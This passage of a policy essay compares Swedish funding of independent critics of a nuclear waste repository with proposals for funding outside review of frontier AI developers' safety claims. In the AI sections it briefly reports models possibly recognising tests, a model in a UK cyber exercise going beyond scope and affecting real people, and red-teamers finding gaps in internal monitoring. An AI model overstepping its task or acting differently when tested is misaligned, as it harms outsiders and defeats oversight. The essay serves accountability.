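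Miljödepartementet published its proposal in July 2022, the same month the government announced the end of the Council. The proposal kept the old ceilings and cut the membership threshold from 1,000 to 100. The fund would pay for work on the stepwise review and on the yearly meetings about local environmental issues that the government had required SKB to hold. Payments would stop when routine operation began. A separate state grant would cover other kinds of waste and international work.

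The fund would still not pay for the organisations to take part in the environmental court's examination or to appeal against the court's permit. The ministry wanted to avoid making the industry pay one side's legal costs. It left open whether an organisation could use the money to appeal against SSM's decisions in the stepwise review. The Council had argued that the Aarhus Convention might give organisations that right.

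The ministry planned for the changes to take effect on 1 January 2023. The government that proposed them had lost the election by the time the ministry received the replies to its consultation in October 2022.

### Did only the industry object?

MKG later wrote that only the nuclear power industry had opposed further funding. The bill's account of the consultation makes it possible to check this:

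| Position on the proposed grants | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Supported them or had no objection | The Council, three county administrative boards, Östhammar, Oskarshamn and the environmental organisations, among others |
| No objection in principle, but wanted clearer rules | The National Debt Office |
| Wanted the organisations' role defined first | SSM |
| Opposed them | SKB, Vattenfall, Sydkraft Nuclear Power and Kvalitativ kärnavfallsinformation |

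MKG was nearly right. Three of the four named opponents were SKB and companies with a stake in it. The bill lists the fourth, whose name means roughly "high-quality nuclear waste information", without describing it. But MKG's summary leaves out SSM's reservation, which mattered because SSM would run the review that the organisations wanted to follow. The government would have found it harder to drop the grants if SSM had called the organisations' comments useful and asked for the money without conditions.

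The Environmental Protection Agency (Naturvårdsverket) was also reluctant. In its *Yttrande över Miljödepartementets promemoria* (2022), it objected to taking over administration of the state grants from SSM, but did not comment on whether the fund should pay for others.

Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, was one of the companies that opposed the government's proposal. In its *Remissvar avseende "Promemoria Långsiktig finansiering"* (2022), Vattenfall supported paying the municipalities, because they have to take part in consultations and cannot refuse the extra work. But it argued that environmental organisations exist to promote their own aims and have no duty to do broad and objective work on the repository.

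Vattenfall was right about the difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. A municipality with a duty to comment can do so in a page, and Östhammar had by then consented to a project that brings it jobs, whereas the organisations had a reason to look for faults. The grant rules already required the organisations to account for the money, which addressed any worry Vattenfall had that they might take it and do little.

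In their comments on the municipalities, SKB and Sydkraft went further and questioned whether anyone except SSM should have the right to review a safety report, given the technical knowledge required. Limiting review to SSM would also have excluded the corrosion researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology.

### The bill without the grants

The bill gave the municipalities nearly everything the ministry had proposed for them, but left out the organisations. The government argued that the process had entered a new, more technical phase now that the site was settled, and that the public could follow it largely through the municipalities, which would receive more money. Organisations could apply for the Environmental Protection Agency's general grants for work towards the national environmental goals.

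In *med anledning av prop. 2023/24:41*, Hanna Gunnarsson and five other Left Party members objected that the government was discarding expertise built up over many years. They wrote that it had removed all the earmarked money from 2024 and also cut the general grants, for which many other organisations were competing. The Greens called the money available from those grants marginal compared with the earlier support. They also cited an EU directive that requires member states to give the public suitable opportunities to take part in licensing nuclear facilities.

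The argument about a technical phase is weak. If the remaining questions are harder, reviewers need more specialist knowledge, and a small municipality such as Östhammar may not have it. MKG's few employees were not corrosion scientists, but they had spent years learning which experts to ask. The government could reasonably say that the original grants were meant for the consultation and the choice of site, which were both over. That was a reason to write new rules, as the ministry had done, rather than to stop paying.

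Municipalities cannot easily take the organisations' place either. The government expected them to review SKB's work "from a local perspective", and it repeated that they could not pass the fund's money on to local environmental groups. The general grants, the other possible source of money, came to about SEK 35 million in 2020, a small sum for the number of environmental organisations that depended on it, which worked on everything from forests to the sea.

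The ministry warned in 2022 that without the changes, both organisations and municipalities might withdraw for lack of money, which could eventually prevent public insight. The government repeated the warning almost word for word in its bill but mentioned only the municipalities.

When parliament's defence committee considered the bill on 2 May 2024, two of its seventeen members, one from the Left Party and one from the Greens, supported bringing back the grants. The Social Democrats had led the government that proposed the grants, but their five members joined the Centre Party in asking only for more money for the municipalities. The majority agreed with the government, as Försvarsutskottet records. Parliament then passed the bill without the grants, and the changes took effect on 1 July 2024.

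Responsibility therefore lies with more than one government. A Social Democratic government ended the Council, a centre-right government confirmed this and stopped the grants, and the Social Democrats did not fight for the grants in committee. Those who used independent review of nuclear waste valued it, but few politicians supported it after the main decision.

### What was left from 2024

MKG learned in February 2023 that it would get no state money for 2024. In its last year of state funding, it continued some of its work on a reduced grant while closing its Gothenburg office. The director, its last employee, left on 31 December. The board now runs the organisation with volunteers and is particularly interested in how to warn future generations about the waste. It has kept the website, with its record of almost twenty years of review, but could not promise to update it.

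Since 2025 the municipalities have been able to charge the fund for more of their work. They can now charge for work on the stepwise review, for reviewing the research programmes and for the yearly meetings on local environmental issues. The yearly limit for each municipality has not changed. Östhammar can now be paid for the kind of review it gave up in 2019, when the Debt Office refused it money. Once routine operation begins, the fund will still pay for informing the public and reviewing the research programmes, but no longer for work on the stepwise review.

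Milkas continues to comment without a grant, but a funder would want to improve its opinion on the 2025 research programme. Milkas asks SSM to send out every safety report for public comment, which is sensible because SKB has moved so much detail into those reports. It also complains that SKB does not mention the KTH researchers' results, and cites two recent articles in a corrosion journal that SKB could be asked to answer. But much of the text is about cancer and other diseases, and it lists the fungi that kill elms and ashes as examples of species loss from mutations after 1945. SSM's staff have to read through this to find the useful points. The loss of funding may not be the cause, since Milkas had always opposed the method, but a grant could have paid a specialist to write the section on copper.

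The plans for new reactors will raise the question of funding again. Milkas (2024) commented on a government model for financing at least 2,500 megawatts, about two large reactors. An inquiry has since proposed a single system for handling the waste from new reactors, and the Debt Office has been working on how to pay for it. In its *Yttrande över Remiss av Riksgäldskontorets delredovisning* (2025), Varbergs kommun, the municipality with the Ringhals nuclear plant, supported a proposal to compensate municipalities for their costs.

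Critics may have fewer opportunities to use any money they get. In April 2025 Milkas objected to a proposal that it said would remove the environmental court's examination of new reactors and let construction begin before SSM had approved all the safety reports. Critics of the copper canister had the most effect in the environmental court, so grants would be worth much less in a process without such a hearing.

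The government formed after the September 2026 election can appoint a new council by itself. The government would have to ask parliament to change the Financing Act to let the fund pay for reviewing the stepwise process.

### Choosing when the scrutiny ends

Sweden tied both the grants to critics and the council to the decision on the repository, or to the application for it. That end point was too early because the government left much of the evidence for SSM to judge later. A better end date is the approval of the last safety report before routine operation, as the ministry proposed for the grants in 2022. Paying the grants at their ceiling of SEK 3.5 million a year for fifteen years would have cost SEK 52.5 million, or 0.035 per cent of the project's estimated cost. A smaller arrangement could then continue until the repository closes, with reviewers called in when SKB changes the design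 or an experiment gives an unexpected result.

Yearly budgets made the grants easy to stop. Nine months after MKG heard that its money would end, the bill explained why the industry should not replace the funding. A grant period of about five years, with a renewal decision at least a year before it ends, would give an organisation time to finish its reviews and hand over its files. Avoiding renewals in election years would also help, because a new government may not want to keep its predecessor's promise.

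An act of parliament has provided for the municipalities' funding since 1996. In 2022 the organisations suggested moving the details to the ordinance, but the government preferred to keep the municipalities' rights in the act, partly because this made their funding more secure. It was right about that, but the act was probably not their only protection. The municipalities had also held a veto over the repository, and the government will need other municipalities to accept new facilities.

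The act still allows grants to organisations, but only for siting, so the provision became useless for this repository once the government approved the site. It may not help with new reactors either, because the existing fund is meant to cover only the reactors now in operation.

An act should therefore state the purpose of the funding broadly and say when the funding ends, and leave amounts and application procedures to an ordinance. An act could protect a council in a similar way by requiring an independent body to give an opinion on each safety report. The government could still propose abolishing the council, but it would have to give parliament its reasons and win a vote. However, a body protected by law may carry on after it has stopped being useful. An outside evaluation every five years or so would reduce that risk, provided someone other than the body itself chose whom to interview.

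## Adapting the arrangement to AI developers' safety claims

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, also write the main arguments that those models are safe. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) structured as a safety case. One of its numbered claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Anthropic concedes in a section on limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. But unlike SKB, Anthropic was not applying for approval, and it could keep releasing models even if readers rejected its argument.

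### Who checks the claims, and who pays

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In the first exchange, both sides revised their texts several times, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) found in May that part of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to change the public version. Within months, these reviews improved the written argument, though not necessarily the models.

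METR reviewed two sections of the August report, and its review of the misalignment section came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

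By then Anthropic had offered METR better terms. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access as its staff, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require redactions. The first results came out on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative because, it said, the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI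 faster.

METR therefore learned more under the new terms, but outsiders could check less of it. METR could still say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. Swedish reviewers had no such arrangement for the internal LOT documents that SKB declined to hand over.

METR is funded by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its list of updates. Accenture, a consultancy that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, is paid directly by Anthropic. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), so it is both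 a contractor and a customer of the company it evaluates.

Some reviewers work for governments. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models with the developers' cooperation. On 4 August 2026 it published a report on an exercise in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. Anthropic published a detailed reply 80 days later, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as a further report from the institute. The Swedish Council never managed to make this exchange of official finding and written answer routine, although here too the developer decided how and when to reply.

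The European Union has the nearest equivalent to the Council, a scientific panel established under its AI Act. The panel's 60 experts advise the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members serve renewable two-year terms, may not work for or have a contract with a provider, and must make their interests public.

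Under the European Commission's *Article 9 Remuneration* (2025), experts on the panel receive a fee for work as a rapporteur or contributor on tasks that the AI Office has requested. On this wording, an expert who investigates something unasked is not paid. This is a weakness, because the panel's power to raise an alarm is most useful for problems the AI Office has not asked about.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance with the rules on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report must describe whether the developer complied and make recommendations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* adds that the law sets criteria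 for independence, including financial ones. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

None of this money goes to public-interest critics of the kind Sweden paid. The closest proposal comes from Anthropic, which acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and would prefer the money to come from a pool or from governments. A pool that developers pay into and somebody else spends would resemble the Nuclear Waste Fund. But Anthropic had professional evaluators in mind, so a consumer association or a trade union would need a separate entitlement to the money.

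### Six conditions the Swedish critics relied on

MKG could use its grant because SKB needed permission, a court had to hear objections, much of the evidence was public and MKG had years to read it. MKG also had a funder to pay its staff and the backing of member organisations with some standing. AI governance has some of these conditions, but in different places.

| Jurisdiction | What developers must provide | What the public sees | Who pays for outside review |
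|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A transparency report by the time of release; a yearly audit from 2028 | Summaries, with redactions | The developer |
| New York, from 2027 | A transparency report by the time of release; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Summaries, with redactions | Nobody; developers share the regulator's costs |
| California | Nearly the same reports as in New York | Summaries, with redactions | Nobody |
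| European Union | Risk assessments and documentation for the AI Office | Little of the underlying evidence | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests |
| United Kingdom | Access for testing, by agreement | What the AI Security Institute publishes | Taxpayers |

No jurisdiction in the table requires anyone to approve a developer's safety document. In Illinois, a developer must publish its report before or when it deploys the model (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but nobody has to accept the report first. New York comes closest in form. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact persons. A legislature could use the same mechanism for a safety document, though the hard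 part would be deciding who approves it and by what standard.

The most serious gap is the lack of a forum that has to hear critics, because the Swedish critics had most effect at the main hearing in 2017. Illinois's frontier AI safety law gives private parties no right to sue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU panel can alert the AI Office, but a critic cannot question a developer in front of the panel. In September 2026, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on AI incidents, but senators choose their witnesses and do not have to reach a conclusion about a particular model.

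AI developers publish more safety evidence than the law requires. The laws mainly require summaries, and New York lets a developer redact these to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it justifies the redactions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

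Publication alone would not make AI claims as easy to check as SKB's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass such tests. SSM could compare SKB's calculated risk with a legal limit, but Anthropic rates its risks in words such as "low" and "very low", so critics have no agreed number to challenge. Cotra is right that this calls for public evidence more than for another trusted opinion. Some of the money for AI critics would also have to pay for devising tests, which MKG never had to do for copper.

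None of the state laws guarantees any time to read a developer's report between its publication and the model's release. The August report is 186 pages long, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), while SKB's main safety report alone is about 900. An office of MKG's size could read the August report in a week. Unpaid commentators already provide useful scrutiny, but they cannot ask to see the logs. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the report at length and draws attention to an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

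New York law has most of what is needed to make AI developers pay for such an arrangement. Section 1428 lets the state divide the cost of administering its law proportionally among large developers, much as the Swedish fee does among reactor owners. But it covers only administration, so grants to critics would need an amendment. Sweden's experience with the word "siting" is a good reason to make that amendment before anyone relies on a generous interpretation of the current wording. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to take control of AI regulation away from the states, so a state levy might not survive.

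METR has donors and staff but no mass membership, so it would not have qualified for a Swedish grant. Trade unions, consumer associations and digital rights groups do have members, but few of them employ anyone who can tell a good model evaluation from a bad one. Swedish nature conservationists similarly lacked expertise on bentonite clay in 2004, and they solved the problem by setting up a joint office. Several unions and consumer groups could do the same within a year if they had the money.

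### Nearly eleven years against a few weeks

SKB waited almost eleven years for the government's answer, but AI models can be replaced within months. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July 2026. The company published it 30 days later, and METR's two reviews followed 97 and 113 days after 15 July. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, and on 22 September METR had published a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Opus 5.5. Customers were therefore already using newer models when METR's reviews of the July models appeared.

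Reviewing every model at the Swedish pace is not feasible, and even three months is too long for a decision about one release. But much of a developer's safety argument carries over from one model to the next. The August report relies on monitoring what the developer's models do inside the company, limiting their access, and securing their weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. These systems change less often than the models do, and outsiders can test them quickly. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

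It therefore makes sense to review a standing safety argument, which the developer would keep up to date. Before a release, the developer would file only what had changed and its reasons for thinking the rest still holds. SKB has to do something similar at each stage of SSM's stepwise review.

Tying all scrutiny to releases would also miss part of the risk, because a model can do damage inside the company without being released. On 15 July, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. New York will require large developers to send the regulator a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A funded critic should be able to comment on those assessments too.

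Comparing developers also helps, since a weakness in one company's argument may turn up in another's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that covered a one-month window and included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Sweden had one applicant and one method, so its critics could make this kind of comparison only with Finland, and only to some extent.

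### Weights that nobody can recall

Most commercial models run on computers that the developer controls. If a reviewer finds a dangerous flaw after release, the developer can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. So reviewing these models after release is still somewhat useful, just as it is useful for SSM to review a repository during construction.

An open-weight release is different because anyone can download the model's weights, and the developer can't find, correct or switch off every copy. Users can also train a copy further to remove its refusals. Discovering a problem a week later may help people defend themselves, but it can't undo the release. Any review meant to influence the decision therefore has to happen before release, including tests of what the model can do after a competent person has tried to remove its safeguards.

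OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 provides a precedent. METR had made recommendations on the experiments OpenAI used to assess the model's dangers, and in October it published a summary of them and of OpenAI's follow-up. Critics outside that exchange could therefore learn what METR had asked for, and what OpenAI did in response, only after the weights were out. A public-interest review would need to make the same exchange public before release, withholding technical details that would help an attacker.

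Publishing a model's weights, like closing the repository at Forsmark, ends the developer's control, and afterwards the safeguards have to work without maintenance. The comparison is useful for timing but fails in several other respects.

Closing a repository is easier to reverse than releasing a model's weights. People could dig the canisters up again at great expense, but no amount of money would recover every copy of the weights. SKB will also have observed the clay and copper for decades before it closes the tunnels, whereas a model may be only a few weeks old when it is released. Unlike the rock around the canisters, people will deliberately try to get round a model's safeguards and will share what works, so a safeguard that has held for a year may fail within hours.

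Spent fuel exists whether or not the government approves a repository, and someone has to look after it. A developer can keep its weights, so refusing permission to release them leaves no hazard behind. Other differences favour release. Open weights let independent researchers study a model without asking the developer, which improves scrutiny in a way a sealed repository cannot. Refusal may also achieve little if another developer, perhaps in another country, publishes an equally capable model the following month. A reviewer should therefore compare the model with what anyone can already download to see what the new weights add.

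These differences justify a stricter rule for open weights, but only for models near the frontier or with a dangerous new capability. Requiring official approval for every small open model would block a great deal of useful research and prevent very little harm.

### A worked design

This illustration assumes a jurisdiction with eight developers above the $500 million revenue threshold of New York's RAISE Act, with a combined yearly revenue of $400 billion. A levy of 0.005 per cent on that revenue would raise $20 million a year. A developer at the threshold would pay $25,000, and one with revenue of $50 billion would pay $2.5 million. The legislature would have to decide whether to count a conglomerate's income from advertising or phones.

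| Purpose | Yearly budget | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to membership organisations | $8 million | At most $2 million each, so at least four recipients if all the money is used |
| Joint tests | $4 million | Experiments that critics and developers agree on in advance |
| Confidential access | $4 million | Secure reading rooms, vetting and computing |
| Standing council | $3 million | Twelve members for one day a week, five staff and commissioned analysis |
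| Administration | $1 million | The grant body and an outside evaluation |

The scheme's total cost is roughly fifty times the Swedish ceiling, but it is small for this industry. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $2 billion in their partnership over five years, or $400 million a year, and the scheme would cost 5 per cent of that annual amount. The commitments METR raised in six months would pay for it for about three and a half years.

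**The grant body.** An agency or foundation with no part in regulating AI would distribute the money. In New York, this rules out the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Grants would last five years and rise with wages. As in Sweden, applicants would need 1,000 members, alone or in a coalition. Their opinion of AI would not matter. At $250,000 a post, the maximum grant would pay for eight people, enough for expertise in one or two subjects. The grant body should limit each recipient to that range, because MKG's two employees tried to cover everything.

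**Joint tests.** Technical groups without members, such as university laboratories, could apply for this money together with a critic. Both sides would write down beforehand which result would count against them. Nobody paid for such an experiment on copper. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter in evaluations, alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

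**Confidential access.** The rules could follow Illinois, where an auditor may see the unredacted versions of published documents under the developer's security protocols, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Two vetted people from each funded organisation would read the sealed material in a secure room and take no copies. They could publish their conclusions and, like METR, say whether these depend on evidence the public cannot see. If a developer and a reviewer disagreed about a redaction, the council would decide within five working days, so that the developer could not remove material just because it was embarrassing.

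The council's twelve members would cover computer science, security, biology, the social sciences and law. Scientific academies would nominate them, and no seat could stay empty for more than three months. Twelve members working one day a week at a full-time rate of $300,000 a year would cost $720,000. Five staff at $200,000 each would bring the total to $1.72 million, leaving $1.28 million for commissioned analysis. If each of the eight developers made four filings a year, the council would have about 16 member-days for each filing, which is tight but workable if a filing contains only changes since the previous one. The council would also hold two public hearings a year that developers had to attend, giving critics the forum they now lack.

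The council and every funded organisation could each make up to five numbered requests per filing. The developer would have to respond in writing, and either accept each request and say when it will comply, or refuse and give its reasons. If a response contained dangerous detail, the council would receive the full version and the public would receive a summary.

| Step | Closed model | Open weights |
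|---|---|---|
| Developer files its safety document or the changes to it | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Last day for requests | Day 15 | Day 45 |
| Developer answers in writing | Day 22 | Day 60 |
| Council publishes its opinion | Day 30 | Day 75 |
| Earliest general release | Day 30 | Day 90, if the regulator approves |

Before releasing a closed model, a developer would have to wait and respond to criticism, but it would not need permission. Only open-weight releases of frontier models would need the regulator's approval, because they cannot be withdrawn. Urgent security fixes would be exempt from the waiting period.

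The August report shows what critics could do with fifteen days. In it, Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, but also uses test results as evidence that unnoticed misalignment is unlikely. A critic could ask how the rating would change if the models recognised twice as many tests as assumed. If Anthropic replied that its other safeguards would keep the rating the same, the critic could ask which ones. The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous use, that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Even without access to confidential information, a critic could ask how the company would now discover such a gap within a week.

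### Objections to paying AI critics

The people who understand frontier models well enough to criticise them tend to know the people who build them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly rejects the idea that the evaluator METR is one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which fear of AI catastrophe is common.

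METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about the early warning threshold suggests that it is not controlled by the company. But Gyges is right that its authority can be revoked, and good character is no substitute for a legal right to see documents. The design therefore gives reviewers access by law and funds them through a third party. It can do little about friendships between reviewers and company staff, but reviewers could declare their ties publicly, as members of the EU panel must, and the grant body could favour people from other fields. Some of the best critics of a monitoring system may be bank examiners or hospital safety engineers who have never met anyone from an AI company.

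Each additional person who reads sealed material makes a leak more likely. METR had two security incidents in 2026 and treated both as near misses (METR, 2026). In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A consumer association's joint office would be an easier target than METR, so the design does not let the office store anything. Critics can also pursue most of their questions without model weights, attack recipes or details of how to make a pathogen. Testing is a separate danger. The UK institute's exercise affected outsiders because a capable model had an internet connection, so funded organisations should run their tests on isolated computers, supervised by someone who does this work professionally.

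In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both are legitimate reasons for secrecy, but a council should treat them differently. It could accept almost any redaction meant to keep information from malicious actors, and ask for a usable summary of anything withheld for commercial reasons.

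Delay would cost far more than the levy. If a new model would raise a developer's $50 billion annual revenue by 5 per cent, a 30-day wait would cost the company about $205 million, ten times the scheme's yearly budget. The public would also lose out if the model would have helped with medical research or with finding security flaws. The developer could avoid most of the wait by filing during its own final tests, and a limited release to selected users could go ahead in the meantime. The remaining loss probably would not be justified for a modest update to a closed model. The waiting period should therefore apply only when a developer changes one of its risk ratings, crosses one of its own thresholds or releases a clearly more capable model.

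Some applicants would want to stop frontier AI altogether. In Sweden, Milkas raised some good questions but also submitted a lot of material that SSM could not use. The limit of five requests would make such a group choose its best ones, and a developer can answer a precise question whatever the motive behind it. The grant body should not reject applicants for their opposition, because a group that expects a disaster has a strong reason to read a developer's safety claims in full, including the appendix on monitoring. It should also try to fund at least one group that could imagine endorsing a release, since that group's objections would carry more weight, as the Environmental Evaluation Group's did in New Mexico.

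Critics could raise questions that auditors and evaluators miss, though companies will also object that they already pay for this work. Some of it does overlap, so critics should receive the auditors' reports to avoid repeating it. But an Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has complied with the rules on its framework, and if the framework sets a threshold too high, the developer can comply and still release something dangerous. Embedded evaluators have a wider task, but they answer questions agreed with the company. A patients' association, or a union whose members will work with the model, may want to know something that neither the company nor its evaluators thought to put in the contract. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, several developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but they remain free to choose which ones.
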